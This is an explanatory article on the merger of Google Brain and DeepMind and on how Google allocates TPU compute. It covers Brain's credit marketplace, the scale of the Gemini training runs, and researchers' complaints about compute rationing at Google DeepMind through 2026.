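# The 2023 merger of Google Brain and DeepMind and how Google divides its AI chips

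## Two laboratories and an internal market for chips, before 2023

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet formed it in April 2023 by merging two of its laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. The merger combined the staff and computing power of both to develop one family of AI models, Gemini.

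Computing power, or compute, means the chips, and the time on them, available for training, testing and running AI models. It is scarce even at Google, which designs its own chips. An allocation is the share of compute that a team, project or customer may use over a given period. Google has not published the allocation of either laboratory. The available evidence consists of executives' remarks in interviews, former employees' recollections, technical papers and outside estimates, which vary in reliability.

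### TPUs and training runs

A tensor processing unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designs for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying big grids of numbers. Google uses TPUs itself, rents them to cloud customers, and gives researchers access to thousands of them through its *TPU Research Cloud* programme. On the programme's website, Google describes the chips as built from scratch for training and running models. The engineers behind the fourth generation of the chip report in *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) that more than 90 percent of Google's own training happens on TPUs.

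A training run is one continuous job that fits a model to data. In the simplest arrangement, every chip works on a different handful of examples and calculates how the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) should change. The chips then exchange their results, apply the combined change and start on the next handful. A large model's parameters have to be split across chips because no single chip can hold them. PaLM, a language model Google published in 2022, has 540 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill about 1,080 gigabytes, and a TPU v4 has about 34 gigabytes of main memory, so the parameters alone take up 32 chips.

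Training at a practical speed requires far more chips than memory alone does. A run that takes 50 days on 3,072 chips would take 2,400 days, more than six years, on 64 chips, even with no loss of efficiency. The chips also have to work at the same time and be connected by fast links, because each step depends on results from all the chips. A few hundred chips that are free on Tuesday and a few hundred more on Thursday therefore can't replace a larger group that is available all at once.

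Damion Yates, a reliability engineer at Google DeepMind, said in Google's *Prodcast Season 5 Episode 8*, recorded in 2026, that most language models train in lockstep, so if one machine slows down or stops, every other machine waits. Adding machines therefore makes the job more fragile. Engineers regularly save the state of the model so that they can restart from the last copy. After a failure, Yates said, the system typically keeps the chips reserved for about an hour, because restarting the run is quicker than moving other people's experiments in and out. During that hour, a very large block of chips may sit idle while the other people who share them can't use them.

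The largest TPU v3 system had 1,024 chips, and a job on it needed a contiguous group of idle ones. A TPU v4 system has 4,096 chips in blocks of 64, and optical switches can join blocks from anywhere in the machine into a "slice" for one job, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Before the merger, a job using a few thousand chips was very big, but production runs have since passed 100,000 TPUs, according to a Google Cloud vice president in Hidden Layers' *From DeepMind's research to production* (2026).

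### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google Brain began in 2011 as a project of the Google engineers Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado and the Stanford professor Andrew Ng. Early on, the team trained a network on ten million unlabelled images from YouTube videos, and it learned to recognise cats. The team later released TensorFlow, a widely used programming toolkit for neural networks, and in 2017 its researchers introduced the Transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use.

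Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind became known first for its work on games, especially AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and then for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Brain's researchers pursued passion projects with little supervision, while DeepMind had a more top-down structure, according to *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, a Bloomberg report of May 2026 in The Star. Hassabis presented AlphaFold in 2018 as DeepMind's first major investment of people and resources in a real scientific problem, which suggests that he decided where the laboratory's resources went. Brain's projects usually consisted of a few colleagues with an idea and a paper to write.

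### The Brain Credit Marketplace

Brain also divided its chips from the bottom up, through an internal system called Brain Credit Marketplace. Four people who did research at Google have described it publicly, all from memory and some years later. David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI, then led Google's language-model work for about a year and helped lead Brain. Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie left Google to found startups. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the Transformer paper and was a leader of the Gemini effort when he spoke.

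Researchers spent credits on chips. Everyone had one credit, Shazeer told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025, and he likened the arrangement to a universal basic income. Dai and Goldie told the Bloomberg reporters in The Star that the price moved with demand, rather as on a stock market, so a credit bought fewer chips when many people were running jobs and more when few were. Anyone who needed more chips than one credit would buy could pool credits with colleagues. Goldie recalled that people also used the credits of teammates who were on holiday or asleep, which she remembered fondly as a way to bond and get something done.

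These accounts do not cover how the system calculated the price, how long a purchase lasted, or whether a manager could overrule the result. But they give enough detail for a small example, with invented numbers and an invented pricing rule. Suppose 20 researchers each receive one credit per day and Brain has 2,000 chips. The system divides the chips in proportion to the credits people spend, so the price of a chip is total spending divided by 2,000. One researcher, the organiser, wants to train a model that needs all 2,000 chips.

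| Invented situation | Credits spent | Price per chip | Organiser's chips | Chips for each other active researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 spend their own credit | 20 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| Quiet day: only 10 spend | 10 | 0.005 | 200 | 200 |
| Quiet day, and the organiser borrows 5 idle credits | 15 | 0.0075 | 800 | 133 |
| 18 colleagues lend their credits, 1 refuses | 20 | 0.01 | 1,900 | 100 |
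| All 19 colleagues lend their credits | 20 | 0.01 | 2,000 | none |

By borrowing idle credits on the quiet day, the organiser gets 40 percent of the chips without asking anyone to stop working, although the nine other active researchers, who did not agree to this, now get a third fewer chips for their credit. The remaining chips are harder to get. If a single colleague refuses, that colleague keeps 100 chips, and a job that needs all 2,000 in lockstep cannot start on 1,900. The organiser cannot outbid the colleague either, because everyone's income is the same.

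The 19 colleagues do not strictly need to lend their credits. If they spend nothing, the price collapses and the organiser's one credit buys the whole machine. But the organiser needs all 19 to stop doing experiments, which adds up to 950 researcher-days over a 50-day run, and any of them can change their mind on any day.

Luan described it in nearly the same way in 2024, in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, saying that a giant job meant persuading 19 or 20 colleagues not to do work. Brain had many more than 20 researchers, so his number is probably a loose recollection of how many people's shares one large job would use up, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact figure.

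### Did the marketplace cost Google GPT-3?

Luan thinks the marketplace kept Google's researchers from reaching critical mass, and that this is why OpenAI built GPT-3 first. OpenAI showed with this language model in 2020 that a Transformer trained on enough text could take on new tasks from a few examples. Google had seemed better placed to build it, because it had the chips, the inventors of the Transformer, and Shazeer, who was already talking about models with a trillion parameters in 2017. Luan said he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, because he expected Google to get there first. He thinks OpenAI would have lost if Google had given Shazeer half of its TPUs.

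Luan is a well-placed witness with an interest in the story. He helped run the winning side, and in 2024 he was chief executive of Adept, a startup which also argued to investors and recruits that a focused company beats a sprawling one. I think the timing matters more than his interest. He saw the marketplace from inside only after GPT-3 existed, in the year or so before he started Adept in January 2022, so he is reasoning backwards about Google in 2019 and 2020.

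Others confirm the facts Luan starts from but are less convinced of his conclusion. Dean, by then Google's chief scientist for AI, said in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, online by February 2026, that he would "somewhat agree", but he complained that chips and people were scattered across the whole company. Brain's marketplace was only part of that problem. Shazeer, who in Luan's version should have had half the TPUs, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Brain's system was quite good at letting researchers drop a failing idea and try another. When leaders hand out the chips, he said, every group has a reason to report that its work is going very well and deserves more. He was not talking about GPT-3, and he also credited top-down allocation with more collaboration and less duplicated work.

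Equal compute credits suited Brain's research for most of its existence. Former employees told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star, that until fairly recently models were small enough for a meaningful project to need little compute. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, played on four TPUs. When nobody knows which small project will matter, equal credits are an efficient way to try many of them. The drawback appears only once the best available idea is to make one model enormous.

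Small jobs were still common late in 2022. Jouppi and colleagues sampled the TPU v4 slices in use across Google, not just at Brain, on one day that November. Of these, 29 percent had fewer than 64 chips, 73 percent had fewer than 512, and 8 percent had between 2,048 and 3,072.

The analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis offers a rival explanation for why Google did not build GPT-3 first. It blames the judgement of Google's leaders, saying that Shazeer made his case in writing and that key decision makers mostly ignored it or even laughed. This account is secondhand and vivid, so it deserves some caution, but it fits Luan's remark that nobody at Google was moving resources towards the ideas that worked. Executives who believed in a giant language model could presumably have bought or reserved chips for it whatever the price in credits.

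Hardware may also have played a part. Jouppi and colleagues write that the fixed, flat layout of TPU v3 made it harder to split large language models across chips, and that Google had too few v3 chips to train such models in a reasonable time. TPU v4 entered service only in 2020, the year of GPT-3. The paper does not discuss why OpenAI got there first, so this is only weak evidence that even a team with all of Brain's credits might have struggled in 2019.

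PaLM does not fit Luan's account well. Google trained it a year or more before the merger, in a run that kept the chips at 57.8 percent of their peak arithmetic speed for 50 days. Jouppi and colleagues give no chip count for PaLM, but they write that it trained on TPU v4 "supercomputers", in the plural, and that slices of about 3,000 chips reduced the training time of large language models, so it is safe to infer that PaLM used thousands of chips. PaLM was not an isolated case, since large language models accounted for 31 percent of TPU v4 use for training over 30 days in October 2022.

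The public record does not show how PaLM's team obtained its chips. If the team pooled credits, the marketplace could support a very large training run. If executives assigned the chips directly, they could bypass the marketplace, and it is unclear why they did not do so sooner. Either way, the marketplace alone did not stop Google from training very large models, though it may well have slowed Google down. PaLM came two years after GPT-3, and the need to get many colleagues' consent for every large job is a believable cause of some of that delay, along with executives' doubts and unsuitable machines.

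### How DeepMind got its chips

Much less public evidence exists about DeepMind. The best is Yates's account, on Google's podcast, of what he found when he moved there about ten years ago. DeepMind ran experiments on Google's infrastructure and also kept a separate data centre with its own chips, left over from before Google bought the company. DeepMind had no team to plan compute, so his first job was, in effect, to raise the quota whenever researchers ran out.

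Yates called the quotas at the time "very ad hoc and broken". A researcher would launch an experiment, learn that no chips were left, and tell the hundred or so others in the company to start using another data centre. When DeepMind gained access to a further data centre, its researchers doubled their experiments and kept nothing in reserve. Google's standard dashboards did not show how much of a chip's capacity a job was using, so Yates built tools to measure it and to send warnings before the chips ran out. His reliability team did the work of a compute planning team until DeepMind set one up.

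None of this resembles a market or quite fits the orderly hierarchy that "top-down" suggests. Priority projects do seem to have been well supplied with computing power. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo, told Bloomberg reporters, in a story published in The Star, that he had ample computing power for it. But both men describe the supply of chips inside DeepMind. Google has published no account of how it set DeepMind's total or weighed it against Brain's.

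In 2021 and 2022 both laboratories were using their chips to build similar large models. Google had LaMDA, a model for conversation, and PaLM. DeepMind had the language models Gopher and Chinchilla, and Flamingo, which takes in images as well as text. Dean objected to this division in an internal memo that led to Gemini. The company above both laboratories had chosen to fund two sets of large models. Brain's marketplace doesn't explain the division, since it allocated chips only among Brain's own researchers.

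## The merger and the single Gemini effort, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the chatbot's popularity reportedly led Google's management to issue a "code red", according to The Next Web. On 20 April 2023, Google merged its two AI laboratories. Their researchers were already working together on Gemini, a project that Jeff Dean traces to a one-page memo he wrote.

Dean recalled in an interview with Latent Space that the memo had told colleagues Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Brain and other parts of Google Research had language models, other groups there had multimodal models (which handle images, sound or video as well as text), and DeepMind had Chinchilla and Flamingo. It bothered him as much that Google's best people were divided as that its chips were. He proposed one effort to train a single model, multimodal from the start, and named it Gemini.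 The word is Latin for twins, which suited two organisations coming together, and is also the name of the NASA programme that prepared the way for Apollo.

Google has not published the memo, and Dean gave no date for it. DeepMind presented Chinchilla and Flamingo in the spring of 2022, so Dean probably wrote the memo between then and March 2023, when the press learned of the joint project. He may have been reacting to ChatGPT, or he may have reached the same view months earlier from watching three sets of large models compete for chips.

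### Joint work before the merger

Jon Victor and Amir Efrati broke the story for The Information, under a headline about Google and DeepMind pausing their grudges to chase OpenAI. The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is going all in* dates their report to March 2023, several weeks before the merger. According to Ynetnews' *AI wars*, both laboratories wanted to build a competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4 and had realised how much computing power that would take. Analytics India Magazine, also citing the report, named Dean as the project's leader. These articles all retell The Information's story, so they count as one source.

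On the day of the merger in April, Hassabis wrote in a note to staff, which Google DeepMind (2023) published, that he, Dean, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and the senior vice president James Manyika had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months". He did not mention Gemini by name, but his note and a press report from March agree well enough to establish that the collaboration came before the merger.

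Alphabet had also begun to draw DeepMind closer. It said in February that from the start of 2023 it would count DeepMind among its corporate costs instead of its "Other Bets", the category for investments with less immediate impact (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*).

The number of chips the joint project had in March is unknown. The work may have been mostly planning and small experiments, since Gemini was still at an early stage when Pichai presented it in May. Google announced the finished models in December.

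### The new roles

Hassabis became chief executive of Google DeepMind. He gave up the post in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai and serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research. In the note Google published, Pichai put him in charge of the company's most important technical AI projects, beginning with "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models". Two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams.

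Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's research leaders, led a new scientific board that would oversee the merged unit's research. Manyika took over Google Research, which no longer included Brain but still covered algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI.

For the division of chips, the merger mainly changed who could settle a dispute. Brain had belonged to Google Research under Dean, while DeepMind was a separate Alphabet company under Hassabis, so the two had no common superior below Pichai, the head of Alphabet. After April, Hassabis could in principle decide whether chips went to a language model in California or one in London without involving Pichai.

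Pichai wrote that the merged unit would have the backing of Google's "computational resources", and Hassabis listed computing power alongside infrastructure and talent. Neither said how many TPUs the unit would get or how many Google Research would keep. Google has kept the unit's allocation private, as it did those of the two laboratories.

### Compute as a reason for the merger

Pooling means assigning chips from formerly separate allocations to one project. Google's leaders have confirmed that a single project replaced the separate ones and that compute was one of their reasons. The natural inference is that chips once used by Brain and DeepMind went to Gemini, but Google could also have trained Gemini largely on newly installed machines and left most of the old allocations unchanged.

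Hassabis has given compute more weight over time as a reason for the merger. In July 2023, he said on the podcast Decoder that several leaders had discussed a "big collection of factors", including compute, the maturity of the technology and a new approach to research, according to the transcript in The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (2023). The following spring, in Kantrowitz's interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis's Q&A With Big Technology on AI* (2024), he said the merger had happened "partly" because projects such as Gemini were massive in personnel, compute and organisation. By February 2026, he was treating compute as close to decisive, saying in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) that Google "didn't have enough compute to have two frontier projects under one house". A frontier model is one of the most capable in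 the world when it is released.

Hassabis did not invent the chip shortage as a reason for the merger in hindsight, though it is a more flattering reason than a rival's success. Before the merger, The Information had already connected joint work between Brain and DeepMind with the need for compute. He may have become freer to talk about a shortage once Gemini was doing well.

Google had an enormous number of chips in 2023, but it used them for its own products and cloud customers as well as for research. His "not enough" must mean not enough left after those other uses, at the priority Google was willing to give AI research. The shortage was therefore a result of Google's choices as well as a physical limit, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed without allocation figures.

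By contrast, *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Brain contributed the compute and DeepMind the research culture. The article is a journalist's summary of a podcast and gives no figures, so it can't show which laboratory had more chips.

### What the Gemini run required

*Gemini* (2023), the first technical report on the models, describes how Google's Gemini Team trained the largest of them, Gemini Ultra, on a large fleet of TPU v4 chips in several data centres. Google also used the newer TPU v5e for the Gemini family, depending on a model's size and configuration.

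The team divided the work to suit the speed of the connections. Within a "SuperPod", a full system of 4,096 TPU v4 chips, the chips split the model's parameters among themselves. Each pod processed different examples, and the pods combined their results over Google's ordinary data centre network, which is slower than the links inside a pod but fast enough for this exchange. All the pods trained in sync. Google later trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 newer chips each, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

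Failures become more frequent in proportion to the number of chips. If a chip failed once in five years on average, a figure used here only for illustration, a single pod would lose a chip about every 11 hours, and ten pods would lose one about every 64 minutes. Each loss would interrupt the whole run.

Reloading the last saved copy of the model from storage was too slow at Ultra's scale, so the team kept copies of the model's state in the memory of the running chips and recovered from an intact one. It also kept a few 64-chip blocks in every pod as spares, which the optical switches could bring in within about ten seconds.

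The team measured the benefit as "goodput", the share of elapsed time spent computing useful new steps. Goodput for the largest job rose from 85 to 97 percent, even though Ultra used far more chips than PaLM or its successor PaLM 2. In the ten-pod example, 85 percent goodput means losing almost ten minutes per failure, and 97 percent means losing less than two. The improvement equals the full-time output of about 4,900 chips, more than a pod.

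A damaged chip can return a wrong number without reporting an error. The team expected this to affect training every week or two, so it built the system to give exactly the same result whenever a step is repeated. If the results differ, some machine is faulty, and engineers can track it down.

The team writes in the report that it minimised planned "preemptions", in which a running job loses its chips to another job. Few jobs at Google can have had higher priority than Gemini Ultra, whereas a run that depended on colleagues' credits in the Brain Credit Marketplace had no such protection from preemption.

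A run like this also helps produce smaller models. The team trained the small Nano models, meant for phones, by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Dean told Latent Space that a company needs a frontier model before it can distil from it. Two laboratories that both wanted good small models would therefore each have wanted a giant one, duplicating much of the work.

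### Could the old training runs add up to Gemini?

According to a simple account of the pooling, Brain and DeepMind each had enough chips for a large model, and together they had enough for Gemini. This account can be checked against published figures.

Researchers usually measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The standard estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). For every token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of six.

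PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Google has not disclosed Gemini Ultra's parameter count or how many tokens it was trained on. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of training runs and often has to estimate their size from indirect evidence, as its *Estimation* explains. The group estimated Ultra's training compute at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in February 2024 and later at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

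The last column of the table shows how many days each total would take on one TPU v4 pod if the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second.

| Training run | FLOP | Days on one pod |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Brain and Google Research) | 2.53 × 10²⁴ | 65 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 0.59 × 10²⁴ | 15 |
| Both together | 3.12 × 10²⁴ | 80 |
| Gemini Ultra, lower estimate | 50 × 10²⁴ | 1,284 |
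| Gemini Ultra, higher estimate | 90 × 10²⁴ | 2,312 |

The PaLM and Chinchilla training runs together were about 6 percent of the size of Gemini Ultra's on the lower estimate for Ultra, and 3.5 percent on the higher one. Adding Chinchilla's run to PaLM's increases the total by less than a quarter, but Ultra's run was about 20 times the size of PaLM's even on the lower estimate. Most of the growth must have come from something other than combining the two earlier runs.

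Faster chips explain little of the increase over PaLM, which had also trained on TPU v4. The newer v5e may have helped indirectly by taking on other work and freeing more v4 chips. Better recovery from failures contributed perhaps 14 percent. The remaining explanations are more chips and more time. To finish Ultra in 100 days, twice as long as PaLM's run, Google would have needed about 13 pods, or 53,000 chips, on the lower estimate and about 23 pods on the higher one. It could get them only by building more machines, giving Gemini a much larger share of its existing machines, or both.

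SemiAnalysis favoured the first of these before Gemini's release. It predicted that Google's infrastructure buildout would let the company exceed GPT-4's training FLOP fivefold by the end of 2023 and had put it on a path to twentyfold a year later.

The table shows that the combined compute of the two earlier flagship runs would not have been enough for Ultra, but it seriously understates what pooling could have provided. A final training run uses only part of a laboratory's compute, since researchers also need chips for experiments, failed attempts and smaller projects. If PaLM and Chinchilla had each used a tenth of their laboratory's compute for a year (a hypothetical fraction), the two laboratories' combined yearly total would have been about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or more than 60 percent of the lower estimate for Ultra. In that case, pooling their whole allocations could have supplied much of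 what Gemini needed, provided that most other research stopped.

The dates also affect the comparison, because both older runs were complete by the spring of 2022 and Google's fleet kept growing afterwards. PaLM 2 would be a closer comparison, but Google has not published its size. If PaLM 2 took three times as much arithmetic as PaLM, which is only a guess, the three runs together would still be about a fifth of the lower estimate.

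### One large model or two smaller ones

If each laboratory had built its own Ultra, Google would have needed twice the compute for two similar models. The merger could relieve the shortage without adding chips, by removing one of the two requests for compute. Hassabis's argument therefore does not depend on the combined size of the laboratories' earlier training runs.

If Google had instead divided Ultra's compute equally between the two laboratories, each would have trained a model with about 29 percent fewer parameters on about 29 percent fewer tokens. This estimate assumes that parameters and tokens increase in equal proportion, as in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. The Gemini Team used that paper's method to choose the number of training tokens for its largest models. Each run would still have used about ten times as much compute as PaLM.

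So Google could probably have trained two very large models. It is less clear whether both would have been frontier models. If SemiAnalysis was right about the fivefold lead over GPT-4, even half of Google's effort would have exceeded GPT-4 by the end of 2023. But Google's leaders were deciding in April, with the chips they had then, and they had to expect OpenAI to keep growing. Hassabis's claim is plausible, but somewhat stronger than these numbers can support.

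### People, decisions and products

The two laboratories were duplicating people's work as well as compute. Dean's memo was also about people, and Hassabis told The Verge that he wanted to "deduplicate" overlapping efforts. Few engineers can keep a training run going across several data centres, and a company cannot hire more of them as easily as it can buy chips. Google would have had a reason to put its best people on one model even if it had unlimited TPUs.

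In his note to staff, Hassabis also complained mildly about how the company made decisions, calling for greater speed and a simpler way of deciding what to focus on. This complaint is hard to separate from the compute argument. When chips are scarce, slow decisions delay projects because nobody can commit a large block of machines until the company decides which project should have them.

Most outsiders at the time attributed the merger to pressure to ship products. Alba and Love presented it as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in AI, and noted that people inside the company saw DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in Google's products. When The Verge's interviewer suggested that ChatGPT had led to the merger, Hassabis accepted the timeline but called the connection "more indirect". He said that several companies had models of about the same ability and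 were surprised by the public's appetite for them. He concluded that AI was ready for everyday products and that this called for more focus than Google's tradition of letting many projects develop at once.

The timing of the merger supports the product explanation. Large models had been getting more expensive for years, and the two laboratories had been duplicating each other's work since at least 2021, yet Google merged them only after ChatGPT was released. A shortage of compute explains Google's desire for a single Gemini much better than it explains why the merger came that spring.

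Compute also does not fully explain why Google chose a merger. Brain and DeepMind were already building Gemini together in March as separate organisations, and Pichai could have assigned chips to the joint project without changing anyone's manager. But that would have left two leaders free to start rival projects and ask for chips again, with only Pichai to decide between them. The merger gave Hassabis the authority to refuse such a request before anyone had used a month of TPU time on the project.

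## Gemini and other research inside Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2026

Once Google had a single flagship model, the competition for chips moved inside the merged laboratory, between Gemini and the other research its staff wanted to do. The fullest public account is the Bloomberg report of May 2026 in The Star, which draws on four named researchers who have left Google, unnamed current and former employees, and a company statement.

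### How researchers get chips

High-priority projects, above all improving Gemini, get compute first. Google also keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, according to Andrew Dai, who worked in the laboratory until at least the summer of 2025. The pool shrinks whenever the company is training a large model.

Researchers who want more than the pool provides have to persuade their leaders. Dai said they often pick short-term questions that might help the next Gemini, because leaders find those requests easier to approve. Noam Shazeer had described similar efforts to persuade leaders under top-down allocation. Anna Goldie, who now runs a startup, said she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

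Reports in other outlets broadly agree. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* recounts the Financial Times' finding that teams working on commercial Gemini products had more access to resources than research teams. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* relays a CNBC report that Google allocates capacity years in advance but that, according to one unnamed source, priorities can shift with little notice.

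Individual leaders also influence which research gets resources. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, Reuters, August 2026) reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who holds no executive title, had pushed resources towards areas he favoured, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Cai's sources also said that staff under some senior leaders, several of whom left that month, had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to Gemini. This fits Bloomberg's finding that access to compute affects which leaders researchers align themselves with.

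By November 2026, AI agents controlled part of Google DeepMind's compute and used it to run experiments for the next Gemini, according to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development. He said this on the laboratory's podcast, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*. The laboratory has not disclosed how much compute the agents control.

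### Ideas that went short

In the summer of 2025, Dai photographed a board game he was playing and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. He wanted to build AI that understands images better, discussed the idea with colleagues, and concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google. He left and founded Elorian, a startup that works on visual reasoning.

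Bloomberg does not report that Dai made a formal request or that anyone refused one. If he gave up before asking, a record of rejected requests would not include his idea, and Google's leaders might not know how many similar ideas they had lost. But rival laboratories had left the same gap, so Google was not alone in putting other work first. Dai said the top laboratories all feel they must build the best coding model.

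Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, thought that too little of the project's compute went to post-training, the stages after the main training run that shape a model's behaviour and skills. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Antonoglou and his colleague Misha Laskin believed this method was the next frontier but were unsure that Google would pursue it. They left in 2024 to found ReflectionAI.

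Their bet on reinforcement learning looks good in hindsight. OpenAI used it to build its "o-series" of reasoning models, the first of which came out that year. Epoch AI assumes that the additional training for these models took between 1 and 30 percent as much compute as training the base models. If Gemini was similar, Google could have increased post-training considerably without taking much compute from its main training run, although the experiments would have needed more. If so, a shortage of chips only partly explains what Antonoglou saw, and the leaders' judgement about what to try next probably mattered more.

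Coding later received fewer resources too, because of tight capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, according to two of Cai's sources. Google declined to comment on this. An engineer still at the laboratory gave a slightly different explanation in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), saying that in 2025 the company was preoccupied with defending search and beating OpenAI at chat. A former employee said in Bloomberg's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026) that Google's own engineers also often ran into capacity limits when using internal AI coding tools.

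### Compute as reward and threat

When Goldie was about to leave, Google offered her more compute to stay. She left anyway and founded Ricursive Intelligence with another DeepMind researcher, Azalia Mirhoseini. The company has raised $335 million. Goldie said it has obtained about as much compute as Google had offered her, but she would not say how much.

Google evidently had chips to give her, and it made them available because it might lose her. That may well have been sensible, since an experienced researcher is hard to replace. But it also gives researchers a reason to threaten to leave, and it favours those who could get funding from investors.

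Tom McGrath, co-founder and chief scientist of the startup Goodfire, said that some researchers at top laboratories work on language models even though their real interests lie elsewhere. They do so, he said, because joining the big training run brings a "carrot of compute and promo", while those who don't join get no AI chips. McGrath was describing top laboratories in general, and he left Google in 2023, so he saw at most the first months of the merged laboratory.

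Google has reassigned researchers as well as chips. Within about a year, it moved most of the original AlphaFold paper authors to other projects, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Some went to Gemini, and others went to scientific work outside it, including enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics.

### The case for putting Gemini first

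A company cannot assemble the chips for a frontier training run from small shares. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If a laboratory had handed out its chips in personal shares of 100, such a run would have needed 400 to 1,000 shares at once. Under Brain's credit system, a few people could have stopped the run by refusing to contribute, so somebody needs the authority to take the chips.

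Using that authority can be hard on researchers. Dai told Bloomberg that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. He is the only named source for the pause, and he did not say which run caused it or how many projects stopped.

Even so, a pause can be efficient. For example, a laboratory might have 100,000 chips and a training run that needs 9 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. In this example, the run speeds up in proportion to the number of chips.

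| | Run gets 70,000 chips, research keeps 30,000 | Research pauses, run gets all 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Run finishes | day 129 | day 90 |
| Research by day 90 | 2.7 million chip-days | none |
| Research by day 129 | 3.9 million chip-days | 3.9 million chip-days |

With the pause, the new model is ready 39 days sooner, and by day 129 research has had as much chip time as it would have had without the pause. But researchers go three months without results and then get more chips than they may be able to use well. The calculation also depends on leaders returning the chips afterwards. If the next large run starts on day 91, research doesn't get them back. Judging by Dai's account of abandoned projects, the delay seems to have become a permanent loss for at least some people.

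There is also a good argument for favouring short-term questions. An improvement to Gemini can reach every Google product that uses the model, whereas a separate project has to find its own users. Pichai has said that leaders make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models "because it's a foundation for everything we do". Google told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute that balances the current needs of customers and users with long-term investment in research. It did not say what share goes to each, so outsiders cannot check the balance.

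The results so far are mixed. Cai reports that Gemini briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025, which would have been very hard without concentrated compute. By August 2026 it had fallen behind again, notably in coding. Central allocation lets a company commit heavily to one plan, but the company suffers badly if that plan leaves out something important.

### Who is complaining

All four named critics left Google and founded or co-founded startups. Founders need to attract investors and recruits, and it helps to tell both that the startup's researchers will have their own chips. The critics' accounts are specific and consistent with each other, which makes them more credible. But researchers whose ideas suited Gemini, and who got the chips they asked for, had less reason to leave or to talk to a reporter.

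Founders are also not typical of the people who left. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the 12 months before August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to figures from Zeki in Fortune (2026). At least 60 percent therefore joined another large AI company, where they would again have to share chips with a flagship model. Some may have expected a bigger share, but few probably expected to escape rationing altogether.

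Few accounts come from people who stayed. The current employees in Nolan's article spoke anonymously, and they and a former colleague attributed the departures mainly to aggressive poaching, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public. One mentioned compute, saying that Google's usual answer to a failing project is a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". Google disputes that staff are leaving in large numbers over its military work. It said in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) that attrition among its AI staff was lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Frustration over chips seems real and fairly common, but nobody outside Google can tell how many people left because of it.

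### How OpenAI divided its compute

The best published comparison is with OpenAI, which rented nearly all of its compute in 2024, so its bills show roughly how much it had. Epoch AI started from press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown investors: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and a research cost spread over several years, of which Epoch AI assumed $2 billion fell in 2024. Training and research together came to $5 billion. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs of the released models. For GPT-4.5 it used the number of chips, the duration and the rental price, and for the others it used the amount of arithmetic.

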